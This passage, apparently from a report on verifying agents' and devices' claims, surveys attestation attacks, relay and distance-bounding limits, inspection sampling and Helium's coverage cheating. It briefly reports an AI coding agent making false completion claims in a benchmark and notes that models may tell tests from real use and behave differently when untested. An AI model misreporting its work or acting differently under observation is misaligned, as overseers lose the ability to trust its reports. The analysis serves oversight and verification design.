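Larger processors contain a trusted execution environment, or TEE, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. A TEE can sign evidence about itself. Intel's versions for servers are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. They encrypt memory and are meant to protect a customer's program even from the company that runs the server.

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from such processors using equipment attached to the server's memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both work because identical data at the same memory address, encrypted under the same key, always produces the same encrypted text. Fixing this requires changing the processor's hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered a key that Intel's TDX uses to certify attestations.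 An attacker with such a key can sign false evidence that no Verifier could distinguish from genuine evidence.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD announced no planned mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), for the same reason. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, and wrote that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

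A more direct attack on attestation followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made servers discard memory updates, so the processor read old encrypted data as if it were current, which is a replay inside the computer. The encryption keeps the data secret but does not check that it is current, because this is hard to do for a cloud server's large memory.

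On Intel TDX, the team used the attack to replace the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The processor then produced a valid attestation report with the false measurement, so the machine passed as trusted. An optional, stronger protection mode stopped some of their other attacks but not this one. The attacker has to control the server's software and needs brief physical access once. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the hardware costs under $200. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

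Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP in which malicious software on the host forges valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip uses that secret to derive the key that signs its reports.

How much these results matter to a Verifier depends on whether it trusts the party guarding the device. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically, which may reassure a customer who trusts the provider's guards. But a Verifier who suspects the owner of the pumping station gains nothing from the owner's physical security. Birkholz and colleagues similarly write that a Verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns.

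All these attacks target cloud servers, and the makers of server processors have invested heavily in protecting their chips. The attacks are therefore a reason for caution about the chip in a camera or a valve controller, though they don't show that it would fail in the same way.

### A correctly attested camera can sign a picture of a screen

Suppose the processor is sound and nobody can extract its key. The Prover hangs a screen in front of the camera and plays a video of a closed valve. The camera is genuine, its software matches the reference values, and the nonce is fresh. The camera will sign the picture of the screen, and every part of the signed evidence will be correct.

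A signature cannot protect against a false scene, because the light from that scene enters the camera before the picture is signed. A challenge to the scene, such as the coded lamps, tests what reaches the lens, while attestation is evidence of what happened to the picture afterwards, so neither can replace the other.

### Signing at the sensor

Many photographs now carry signed information that follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). This information, called a "manifest", can record which device made a picture and how it was edited. It also includes a hash of the image, which makes any later change to the pixels detectable.

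Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that a program can only sign the pixels it receives. In nearly all phones and cameras, the image sensor sends its data to the processor over an unencrypted, unauthenticated link. Someone with access to the hardware could feed a different video into this link, and the device would add a valid C2PA signature to it. Jang infers this from the link's design and from products on sale, and doesn't report testing this attack.

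*Signing Right Away* proposes protecting the picture from the sensor to the finished file. The sensor and the processor would first authenticate each other. The sensor would then encrypt each frame and add a code that reveals any change. The code would be calculated partly from a frame number so that nobody could insert an old frame. A trusted execution environment would decrypt the frame, convert it to an ordinary image file and sign the C2PA manifest. The rest of the phone would receive only the signed file, so a program like the one that forged the robot's images could not alter the picture before it was signed.

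The complete system doesn't exist yet. Jang's prototype calculated only the code that reveals changes, which took about 10 million clock cycles for a frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels. Handling 30 frames a second would have required at least 300 million cycles a second, more than the chip design could reach. Jang concludes that live video requires dedicated cryptographic hardware, which some phone processors already contain. A separate industry framework from the MIPI Alliance secures the link from sensor to processor in cars, but it doesn't produce a signed file that outsiders can check.

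Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted the keys from Canon and Nikon cameras in 2010 and 2011 and so compromised both companies' systems for authenticating images. Keeping the key in a trusted execution environment makes extraction harder, though the attacks on servers suggest that a determined owner might still manage it.

Companies that sell image authentication are also campaigning for its use. Ibrahim (2026), head of public affairs at one such company, Truepic, argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that AI systems should make important decisions only from authenticated images. He cites a survey in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents but only 32% felt very confident of detecting deepfakes. The survey is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't measure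 how well signed images solve it. Ibrahim acknowledges that authentication isn't a complete solution.

For simpler sensors, researchers have built proofs that a particular measuring routine ran. In *APEX* (2020), De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues added a small hardware monitor to a microcontroller. The monitor keeps a flag at 1 only if the chosen routine ran from beginning to end without interruption and nothing altered its output afterwards. The device returns evidence covering the routine's code, its output, the flag and the Verifier's nonce.

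The design also ties the nonce to the run, so the Prover can't combine a new nonce with an earlier result. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the signer to prevent such reuse. With this design, the controller could no longer present the nine o'clock reading at ten, but the proof wouldn't show which room the sensor was in.

### Which machine answered

Parno described this problem for ordinary computers in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008). Malware on a user's computer forwards the attestation request to the attacker's computer, which has a genuine security chip and clean software. That computer signs the nonce correctly. The user concludes that the machine on the desk is safe, although the evidence came from the attacker's machine. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

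The attack is a relay and doesn't break any cryptography. It works because the signature identifies a genuine device but doesn't show that it is the one the user has in mind. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure connection between the evidence and the environment it describes.

Making that connection has proved difficult even for computers on a network. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for ordinary web connections. None of the seven ways the researchers examined to tie the attestation to the connection prevented relays. A customer could verify a legitimate server and then send encrypted data to a malicious one. The affected products included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

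If the Verifier knows the key of one particular camera, perhaps because it installed the camera itself, the Prover can't substitute another one. But the Prover can take that camera off the wall and mount it in front of a different valve, so the Verifier also needs evidence that the camera is still in the right place.

Satellite positioning can't prove where a device is, since civil signals are easy to counterfeit. A short radio range doesn't prove that a device is close, either. *Physical-layer Techniques for Secure Proximity Verification and Localization* (Ranganathan, 2016) recounts how researchers opened a car and drove it away while its key was several hundred meters off. The car's design assumed that the key was nearby if the two could communicate. Signal strength isn't proof either, because an attacker can amplify the signal.

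### The protocol of Brands and Chaum

No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that returns quickly enough must have come from nearby. Brands and Chaum turned this into a protocol in 1993, which they called distance bounding. In one version, it has three phases:

1. The Prover draws k secret random bits, m₁ to mₖ, and sends the Verifier a commitment to them, which works like a sealed envelope. The Verifier can't read the bits yet, and the Prover can't change them.
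2. The Verifier sends one random bit aᵢ at a time. The Prover immediately returns bᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ mᵢ, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The Verifier times each round.
3. The Prover opens the commitment and signs all the bits exchanged. The Verifier checks the signature and the answers.

The slow cryptography happens before and after the timed phase, during which the Prover only compares two bits. Each answer depends on the Verifier's random bit, so a Prover who answers early to seem closer has to guess. The chance of guessing right is 1/2 in each round, or about one in a million for all 20 rounds. An outsider who relays the bits to a distant device delays the answers, and one who makes up answers will almost certainly contradict the signed record.

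If the slowest answer takes a time t, and the Prover needs t_processing to react, the distance satisfies

d ≤ c(t − t_processing)/2,

where c is the speed of light. Suppose the answer takes 300 nanoseconds and the Verifier allows 100 for processing. The bound is then 30 meters. If the Prover secretly has hardware that reacts in 1 nanosecond, it could really be 45 meters away. The bound is therefore certain only if the Verifier subtracts no more than the shortest time that any hardware would need. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but gives a looser bound, here 45 meters.

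Small errors in time produce large errors in distance:

| Error in the measured time | Error in the distance |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 centimeters |
| 1 microsecond | 150 meters |
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometers |
| Half a second | 75,000 kilometers |

Face swaps added a delay of roughly half a second in the Brno experiment, so timing on that scale can't locate anybody on Earth. Ordinary digital signatures don't suit the timed phase either. If a security chip takes 100 milliseconds to sign and this time varies by 1%, the variation alone makes the distance uncertain by 150 kilometers.

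### What happened when engineers built it

Ranganathan reviews several attempts to build the timed phase in hardware. One used very short radio pulses and needed about 100 nanoseconds to process each bit, so a dishonest Prover that answered faster could appear up to 15 meters closer than it was. Another cut the processing time to 1 nanosecond, which reduced that distance to 15 centimeters. Its Prover reflected the Verifier's signal without reading it, using secret bits to choose between two frequencies.

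That speed made the design less secure. Because the answers didn't depend on the challenge, a Prover could give them in advance to an accomplice standing near the Verifier. Researchers call this "terrorist fraud". In "mafia fraud", an outsider relays messages between two honest parties. Ranganathan designed a faster device that does react to the challenge. In his analysis, a Prover with an accomplice could appear at most 4.5 meters closer than it was, and the other attacks could shorten the apparent distance by at most 41 centimeters.

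The form of the radio signal can also let an attacker answer early, by recognizing a symbol before it has completely arrived or predicting what the device will send. Ranganathan cites research showing that predictable message content let an attacker shorten the measured distance by as much as 140 meters in a standard short-pulse ranging system. In his own experiments on systems that use longer signals of rising or falling frequency, the reduction could reach almost 700 meters, depending on the settings.

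Distance bounding gives only an upper limit on a device's distance, because the device can always wait before answering and appear farther away. For a camera beside a valve, an upper limit of a few meters would be useful, but the Verifier would need its own trusted equipment within a few meters of the camera to measure it. The same requirement limits the coded lamps.

An accomplice who has the Prover's secret key can also take the Prover's place. Ranganathan notes that all defenses against terrorist fraud assume the Prover won't hand over its long-term key. A company that wants to deceive the Verifier has no reason to withhold the key, so the protection again depends on whether the company can extract it from its own device.

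### Colluding attackers and proofs of position

Several Verifiers in different places could each measure their distance to a device and together calculate its position. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) shows a limit of this approach when the device has no secret of its own and proves only its position. No protocol can then be secure against several colluding attackers who can copy and store everything they receive, however difficult the protocol's calculations are.

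Suppose two verifiers are on a line, with the device's claimed position P between them. The left verifier sends a random message x and the right one sends y, timed so that both reach P at time T. A device at P would combine x and y and send the answer back to both verifiers.

Now suppose nobody is at P. One attacker, A, stands a distance a to the left of P, and another, B, stands a distance b to the right. B receives y at time T − b/c and immediately sends a copy to A. It arrives at

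T − b/c + (a + b)/c = T + a/c.

This is exactly when a genuine answer from P would have passed A on its way to the left. A already has x, so it can calculate the answer and send it on time. B does the same on the right, so both Verifiers receive correct answers when they expect them.

Chandran and colleagues also showed that secure positioning becomes possible if the Verifiers send so much data that the attackers cannot store or pass on enough of it. Later researchers tried quantum messages, which nobody can copy. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that attackers can still succeed if they share enough entangled particles beforehand, though the known general attacks need an enormous number of them.

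The theorem doesn't apply to a device with a secret key that exists nowhere else, because the attackers at A and B couldn't sign the answer. So a Verifier can get around the theorem's limit by trusting the hardware that stores the key.

### Adding a radar's measurements to an attestation

*ABLA* (Alexandersson, 2026), a master's thesis written with the defense company Saab, describes a protocol that combines the two kinds of evidence. It is designed for small devices that assist a rotating radar and may fall into an enemy's hands. Each device communicates by reflecting the radar's own signal. The protocol challenges the device to attest its software. It also compares the range and direction that the radar measures with the device's expected position, which should reveal a relay or a device that somebody has moved.

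The connection carries only tens of bits per second to the device and a few hundred back, and it works only while the antenna points the right way. In Alexandersson's standard simulation, one attestation took 1.853 seconds. Timing that exchange would show only that the device was within about 278,000 kilometers, most of the way to the Moon. The radar's echo, which requires no calculation by the device, gives a useful range.

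When the two measurements are separate, the object that returned the echo may not be the one that calculated the answer. Alexandersson's formal proof covers the secrecy of the key and the soundness of the attestation messages but not the radar check, and the other tests were simulations of up to 32 devices. The thesis therefore doesn't establish how well the combination would resist a real relay.

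### Checking the location of AI chips

The same ideas have entered export policy. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved chips there through other countries. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes that each chip answer requests from servers at known places and sign its replies with a key stored in the chip, while the servers measure the delay. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some form of location verification.

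Locating a chip requires much less precision than confirming that a camera is beside a valve. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, which excludes mainland China but not Malaysia. In practice the chip must be even closer, since light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Congestion can only make a chip look farther away, so the server can repeat the test and keep the shortest delay. An honest owner far from any server, or on a slow connection, might never get a useful bound.

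A smuggler whose chip is in China can't pass the check by relaying the request there from Singapore, because the answer would arrive too late. Another chip in Singapore can't answer for it either, provided each chip has its own key. The smuggler would have to extract the smuggled chip's key and leave a copy in Singapore.

Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has built software that estimates which country a chip is in, using the chip's attestation features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated the software privately as an option for customers to install. An optional program can help honest owners keep track of their chips, but a smuggler could leave it out unless the law or the chip required it.

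A compulsory version would have to withstand attacks by owners who have the hardware for years. TEE.fail reports that keys extracted from server processors could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies partly on the server around them. To fake a location, a smuggler would need to copy a key out of the AI chip itself, which is a different attack. But the finding shows that the evidence a remote Verifier receives can depend on components other than the chip being located.

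## Unannounced inspections and planted test items

A Verifier can also send somebody to look at the valve without telling the site operator when. The check can be ordinary because its time and place are unpredictable. A visit needs no trusted device at the site, but visiting for every report costs too much, so the Verifier has to judge many reports by checking a few.

On an unannounced visit, the inspector looks at the valve and finds out whether the report about it was true. With a planted test item, unlike a decoy in the mirror room, the Verifier already knows the truth and checks whether the Prover reports it correctly. Airports test X-ray screeners this way through threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it. Some forensic laboratories mix made-up samples into ordinary casework, so their analysts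 don't know which cases are tests.

A planted item tests only the parts of the system that come after the point where it enters. Software adds the fictional weapon after the machine has scanned the bag, just as an injection attack would, so it tests the screener but not the machine. A dummy weapon in a real suitcase would test both. At the pumping station, a stored picture of an open valve in the agent's camera feed would test only how the agent reads pictures. To test the switch, the cable and the database as well, somebody would have to open the valve.

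A perfect score on a few planted items is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that misses a share r of such items gets k in a row right with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. At 95% confidence, 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%. Sixty correct answers in a row lower that limit to 5%, and about 300 lower it to 1%. The planted items must also look like real ones, because language models can sometimes tell tests from ordinary use, and an agent that can may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

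### How many reports to check

Suppose a site submits N reports, of which D are false, and the Verifier checks n of them at random. Each false report escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If these escapes were independent, the Verifier would miss all D false reports with probability

β ≈ (1 − n/N)ᴰ.

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)).

With 100 reports, five of them false, and an acceptable 5% chance of missing all five, the formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.549), or about 45 checks. Whether one false report escapes isn't quite independent of whether another does, because the Verifier doesn't check the same report twice. The exact chance of missing all five is 4.6% with 45 checks and 5.1% with 44, so the approximation is good here.

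The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, also uses an approximation to calculate its sample sizes. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* found that the exact calculation would reduce the sample by at most three items in any case relevant to the agency's work.

The number of checks varies widely with D:

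| Reports | False reports | Checks for a 5% chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 100 | 20 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4,507 |

If at least 5% of the reports are false, the Verifier can be confident of finding one with about 60 checks, however many reports there are. But if only one report is false, the Verifier has to check almost all of them to be confident of finding it.

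In nuclear inspections, the amount of material needed for a weapon sets a minimum for D. The usual formula assumes that all containers hold the same amount, but Jaech and Donoho (1989) said in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally untrue to some extent. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers an operator who gets enough material for a weapon by emptying as few containers as possible. An operator who picks the fullest containers can empty fewer than the formula assumes, so the inspectors need a larger sample.

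Reports about valves have no such minimum. A company that wants to hide one open valve needs only one false report, and a small random sample will probably not include it.

The formula also assumes that a check always reveals a false report. If a check reveals one only with probability s, the chance of missing every false report becomes about (1 − sn/N)ᴰ. The fresh judge in RUIBench caught about 70% of Claude Code's false claims. At that rate, if the judge's mistakes are independent, the Verifier in the example needs 64 checks instead of 45. If s is below 45%, even checking all 100 reports isn't enough.

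Sampling is better for finding out whether an agent is generally reliable than for catching every false claim. In RUIBench, 26% of Claude Code's completion claims were false. If a Verifier checked ten such claims at random against the true state of the scene, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. But if it checked and corrected ten claims out of 100, about 23 false ones would remain among the other 90.

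### Why the inspector has to randomize

So far the number of false reports has been fixed. But a Prover who can choose whether to cheat will consider how likely an inspection is, and the inspector has to allow for that. Game theorists began studying this problem during the Cold War, when the United States wanted to monitor arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) credits Dresher and Kuhn with the first models, from 1962 and 1963. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), treats the subject as an extension of statistical testing to data that someone may have manipulated.

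*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains the problem with ticket checks on public transport. If inspectors check every passenger, everybody buys a ticket, and the inspectors cost money without collecting any fines. The company would then prefer to stop checking, but without checks nobody would pay. No fixed plan is stable, so the inspectors have to check at random.

Let f be the fare, b the fine and e the cost of checking one passenger. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, the company checks a share f/b of passengers, and a share e/b travel without a ticket. With invented prices of €3 for the ticket, €60 for the fine and €1.50 for a check, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% don't pay. The fines then exactly cover the cost of the checks.

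Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines for traveling without a ticket brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus found that the city's figures roughly matched the formula for how often to check. One reason he gives for the shortfall is that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before the check. The worker who closes the valve when he hears about a test has the same advantage. A random schedule helps little if the site operator sees the inspector's car at the gate and has time to act.

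### Visits that the site can count

Dresher's game adds a limited number of visits. The inspector has m visits to spread over n periods, and the site, which plans at most one violation, can count the visits as they happen. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version in which the site may violate several times for different rewards. In the simple case where being caught costs as much as a successful violation gains, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability

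p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m of n periods. The inspector then recalculates p for the periods and visits that remain.

For one visit in 12 months, s(12, 1) is 13 and s(11, 0) is 1, so the chance of a visit in January is 1/13. If no visit has happened yet, the chance is 1/12 in February and rises to 1/3 by November. If the visit is still unused in December, it takes place then. At the start of the year, each month up to November has a 1/13 chance of the visit, and December has a 2/13 chance.

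Even this optimal schedule protects poorly against an operator who waits for the visit and cheats the month after. Such an operator is never caught and can cheat unless the visit falls in December, which gives an 85% chance (11/13) of success. Von Stengel also analyzes "inspector leadership", in which the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance. The operator then behaves legally while visits remain, but has no reason to do so after the last one. If the Verifier instead makes an independent random choice each month, there is no last visit to wait for, but the number of visits, and so the cost, varies from year to year.

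### How much inspection deters cheating

Suppose undetected cheating gains d, detection costs b, and honesty gains nothing. If the probability of detection is P, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − P)d − Pb.

This is negative, and honesty pays better, when

P > d/(b + d).

Suppose a cheater gains 1 if undetected and loses 9 if caught. If an inspection always reveals cheating, inspecting 10% of the time removes the incentive to cheat, and inspecting more often makes cheating a loss on average. If inspectors miss half the violations, they have to inspect 20% of the time to remove the incentive.

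Deterrence can therefore require far fewer checks than detection. Suppose the gain of 1 requires five false reports among 100. Three random checks have a 14% chance of finding at least one, which is above the threshold. The Verifier needed 45 checks to be 95% sure of finding one.

False alarms raise the threshold because honest sites are penalized too. If the inspections wrongly accuse an honest site 5% of the time, and each accusation lowers the site's payoff by 4, honesty has an expected value of −0.2, and the probability of detection must exceed 12%. False alarms also give the inspector a reason to stop inspecting once everybody is honest. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this by credibly announcing the inspection policy beforehand, including the rate of false alarms it accepts.

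These results assume that the inspected party knows the odds, can choose to be honest, and cares about the penalty. The assumptions fit the company that runs the pumping station fairly well, since it could lose a contract or pay a fine. They fit poorly when an agent misreads a photograph, because the agent gains nothing from the mistake and a larger penalty wouldn't help it see better. Avenhaus reports that including passengers who forget to bring their monthly tickets hardly changes the results. Honest mistakes may matter much more with AI agents, given the error rates in RUIBench.

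It is also unclear what counts as a penalty for an agent. Developers can retrain an agent that fails a spot check, and this may improve its later reports even if it never anticipated the retraining. But the improvement comes from training, so the 10% threshold doesn't apply to it. The sampling formula is easier to apply to agents because it works for mistakes as well as lies. The Verifier only has to choose the reports at random after the agent has submitted them and be able to check them reliably.

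### Helium's random radio challenges

Helium, a wireless network launched in 2019, used random challenges on a large scale. Private owners bought radio stations called hotspots for about $400 each and connected them to the internet. The hotspots were meant to carry small messages from devices such as trackers on dog collars. Owners received cryptocurrency for carrying data and for simply providing coverage. According to APNIC's *Measuring a decentralized network* (2022), the number of hotspots rose from about 20,000 in March 2021 to 400,000 less than a year later.

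Paying for coverage required some evidence that a hotspot was where its owner had registered it. Helium's *Proof of Coverage* describes how the network obtained this evidence before 2023:

1. A computer called the challenger used random numbers to select a region and then a hotspot in it.
2. The selected hotspot transmitted a radio packet, known as a beacon.
3. Any hotspot that heard the beacon, called a witness, reported it to the challenger.
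4. The challenger recorded the results on Helium's blockchain, a shared public ledger, and the network paid the hotspots that took part.

The method relied on the radio signals having a short range and weakening with distance. Helium called the resulting record "definitive verification" of the network's coverage. The transmitting hotspot earned more when more witnesses received its signal.

An owner could exploit this by registering several hotspots in different places while keeping them all in one room. *What is Helium Network Gaming?*, by the hotspot manufacturer RAKwireless, gives the example of devices registered in the Arctic that are really in somebody's bedroom. The challenge is fresh, a genuine hotspot transmits the beacon, and other genuine hotspots receive it, but their registered locations are false. Making the challenges harder to predict wouldn't help, because the owner controls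 both the Prover and the witnesses.

Even a genuine result didn't guarantee useful coverage. When researchers at the University of California, San Diego had a device send data for several days from the same room as a hotspot, the network received only 73% of its packets. They also walked through a city and found that the actual reception didn't match a simple model in which each hotspot covers a radius of 300 meters.

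### From challenges to a list of suspects

In December 2021, cheating grew so much that Helium's chief executive thought honest owners were at risk. He had developers build a "denylist" of suspicious hotspots, and later acknowledged that their scripts had wrongly affected some honest ones. The community voted in January 2022 to keep the list. Nova Labs, the company behind Helium, explained that challengers using the list would stop selecting the listed hotspots and ignore their witness reports. It reserved the right to keep its detection methods secret so that cheaters couldn't adjust to them.

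Owners could appeal, but volunteers had to review the appeals by hand. Helium's *IOT Denylist Evolution* (2023) reports that the volunteers received far more requests than they could process, and that many requests gave false information about hotspots that belonged on the list. The false positive rate was small, but some hotspots stayed on the list for weeks or months before anyone reviewed their case. Helium ended individual appeals in August 2023, though owners could still try to prove that a detection method was flawed. Programs rebuilt the list every week.

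One of the new programs used NASA elevation data to find reported radio contacts that should have been impossible. It drew a straight line between the registered locations of two hotspots and measured how much terrain rose above the line. A hotspot went on the list if this amount, across its contacts, was more than three standard deviations above the network's average.

Another program compared which witnesses two hotspots had in common. If A and B are the two sets of witnesses, their similarity is the Jaccard index,

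J = |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|,

the number of shared witnesses divided by the number of different witnesses in total. Two hotspots with ten witnesses each, eight of them shared, have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. This is plausible for neighbors, but the index should fall with distance. If it stays high for hotspots registered far apart, they are probably close together or passing on each other's signals.

Both programs look for contradictions in the answers and would work just as well on beacons sent at fixed times. Helium removed the challenger in February 2023. Helium's *IOT Proof-of-Coverage Roadmap* explains that the old process needed at least five parties to work together, and a hotspot could expect to transmit a beacon only about once every two days. After the change, hotspots timed their own beacons. According to Helium's *IOT Proof-of-Coverage Oracles*, they aimed for one every six hours and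 included a random element to prevent replay and early transmission. The change made measurements more frequent but removed most of the surprise. The roadmap's ideas for making coverage harder to simulate included random changes in signal strength, terrain models, and special hardware that could attest its own location.

Cheating remained a serious problem in at least one region. *HIP 137* (BFGNeil, 2024), a proposal to Helium's community, examined hotspots using the frequency band assigned to China. They received 13.6% of the network's rewards, and detection methods attributed more than 86.9% of that to cheating. If the estimate is right, nearly 12% of all rewards went to false coverage in this region. The hotspots there carried less than two cents' worth of data a day.

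BFGNeil wrote that the cheating was easy to see but hard to detect automatically without side effects. Owners could get around terrain checks by claiming their hotspots were higher above the ground. He therefore proposed stopping all coverage rewards in the region, even though this would also punish honest owners there.

### Why rewards can't fix collusion

Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, studied whether a network like this could pay its participants in a way that makes honesty their best choice. In their model, a "source" knows a fact x, such as its own location. Observers receive signals that depend on x, but the source can manipulate the signals within limits. Let Lₓ be the set of signal patterns the source can produce when the truth is x. Honest reporting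 can be strictly the best choice for everybody only if

Lₓ ∩ Lₓ′ = ∅

for any two different facts x and x′. In other words, no pattern of signals may be compatible with two different truths. If this condition holds, the network can reward participants according to how well their reports agree with one another, using a technique called peer prediction.

For location, Milionis and colleagues assume that observers measure distance by how long the source takes to answer. As in distance bounding, the source can delay its answers to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer. Imagine two observers at kilometers 0 and 10 of a straight road. A source at kilometer 4 can't pretend to be at kilometer 7, because it would have to seem closer to the observer at kilometer 10. A source at kilometer 15 can pretend to be at kilometer 18, because that increases both distances. They prove that the network can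 elicit the true location only if the source is certain to be between the observers or, on a map, inside the area the observers surround.

The proof assumes that the source and the observers act separately. Milionis and colleagues show that when participants can form coalitions, generally no system of rewards makes honesty the best choice. This includes cases where one owner poses as several participants, as Helium's cheaters did. The paper concludes that a network has to deal with this in other ways, such as restricting who can join. The same problem would arise if a company's AI agents vouched for one another's reports, or if an agent hired and paid the worker who confirmed its claim.

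Helium's newer mobile phone network added evidence from outside the group of hotspots. After owners faked locations there too, a rule required hotspots in the most valuable areas to match phone call records before they could earn coverage rewards, according to HeliumGeek, a site that tracks the network. An owner who controls every hotspot in a room doesn't automatically control those records.

In 2026, Helium stopped paying for coverage altogether. In *The Next Era of the Helium Network*, Di Dio, the new chief executive, wrote that the system "still pays Hotspots for existing rather than for being useful". The community approved the change in a vote that ended on July 2, and Solana Compass reports that it took effect on July 29. Helium says proof of coverage had done its job of building a network before it had customers, and doesn't give cheating as the reason for the change.

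Hotspots now earn rewards only for the data they carry. HeliumGeek's *HIP 149 Passed* (2026) reports that 163,607 hotspots for small devices earned rewards on one day in June, shortly before the vote. Of these, 114,267 (about 70%) earned rewards only for coverage. Many of them may have been where their owners said they were.

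## When a generator can produce the answer in time

Helium's cheaters answered random challenges with genuine radios in the wrong places. A Prover with a good enough generator might not need a genuine device or scene. Choosing from a wider range of requests wouldn't stop such a Prover, so the Verifier has to set a deadline the generator can't meet or notice mistakes in its output.

### What a generated answer needs

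The attacker has to receive the challenge, return an answer before the deadline, and match reality closely enough. If the Verifier stops accepting answers after a time D and tolerates errors up to ε, the conditions are

t_receive + t_generate + t_return ≤ D and e ≤ ε,

where e is the difference between the forged answer and the one the real scene would have given.

D and ε can be no stricter than honest devices can meet. Suppose genuine answers from the pumping station take between 200 and 400 milliseconds to arrive, depending on network traffic. The Verifier has to wait at least 400 milliseconds to avoid rejecting the slow ones. A forger whose connection needs only 200 milliseconds then has another 200 to generate the answer.

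An attacker who has studied many earlier challenges and responses can give a better answer in the same time. In the mirror room, where the trained network's error followed the power law E ≈ cN^(−α), the number of training pairs needed to reach the tolerance is

N ≈ (c/ε)^(1/α).

If α is 0.5, an illustrative value, halving ε would quadruple the data the attacker needs and extend the estimated eight weeks of measurement to 32. But a tighter tolerance also rejects more genuine answers. Lowering the room's alarm threshold from three standard deviations above the normal level to two would reduce ε by at most a third, so the attacker would need at most 2.25 times as much data. With one check a minute, false alarms would rise from about two a day to about 33.

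Studying the room in advance also lets a generator do more of its work before the challenge. A full physics simulation of the room can't start until the mirror angles are known, but a network does most of its computing during training and then answers quickly.

An attacker can also learn from trial forgeries if the Verifier reveals how each one scored. Researchers have studied this mostly with image classifiers. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) presents a defense that distorts the scores an attacker sees. With 100 queries, one version kept the classifier 81% accurate against an ordinary attack, but only 57% accurate against the better of two attacks designed with knowledge of the defense. A version with smoother distortions kept accuracy above 76% against both of those attacks. Other defenses record queries to detect an attack in progress. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) cites attacks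 that bypass Blacklight, the leading defense of this type.

The length of the contest also matters. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) modeled computer systems that keep switching platforms to frustrate intruders. The most important factor was how long an attacker needs to prepare relative to the length of the encounter. By analogy, a forger can learn far more from a year of daily checks on a valve than from a single check of an unfamiliar one.

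### Current real-time generators

An interactive world model generates video of a scene that responds to a user's actions, for example by showing what is on the left when the user turns left. Such a model can have a high frame rate and still respond slowly, because many of these models generate several frames together as a chunk, and an action that arrives in the middle of one chunk can't affect the video until the next one. *From Pixels to States* (2026), a survey, therefore separates the time to produce the next frame from the time for a changed instruction to take effect.

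In *Swerve, Don't Wait*, Duan, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a way to apply a new action within the current chunk. They tested two models that generate video of 832 by 480 pixels. Assuming that generation keeps pace with playback, they calculated that the method cuts the response delay from 1,812 to 750 milliseconds for one model and from 1,125 to 417 milliseconds for the other. On the graphics processors they used, the new action took 1.6 seconds to become visible with one model and 9.6 seconds with the other.

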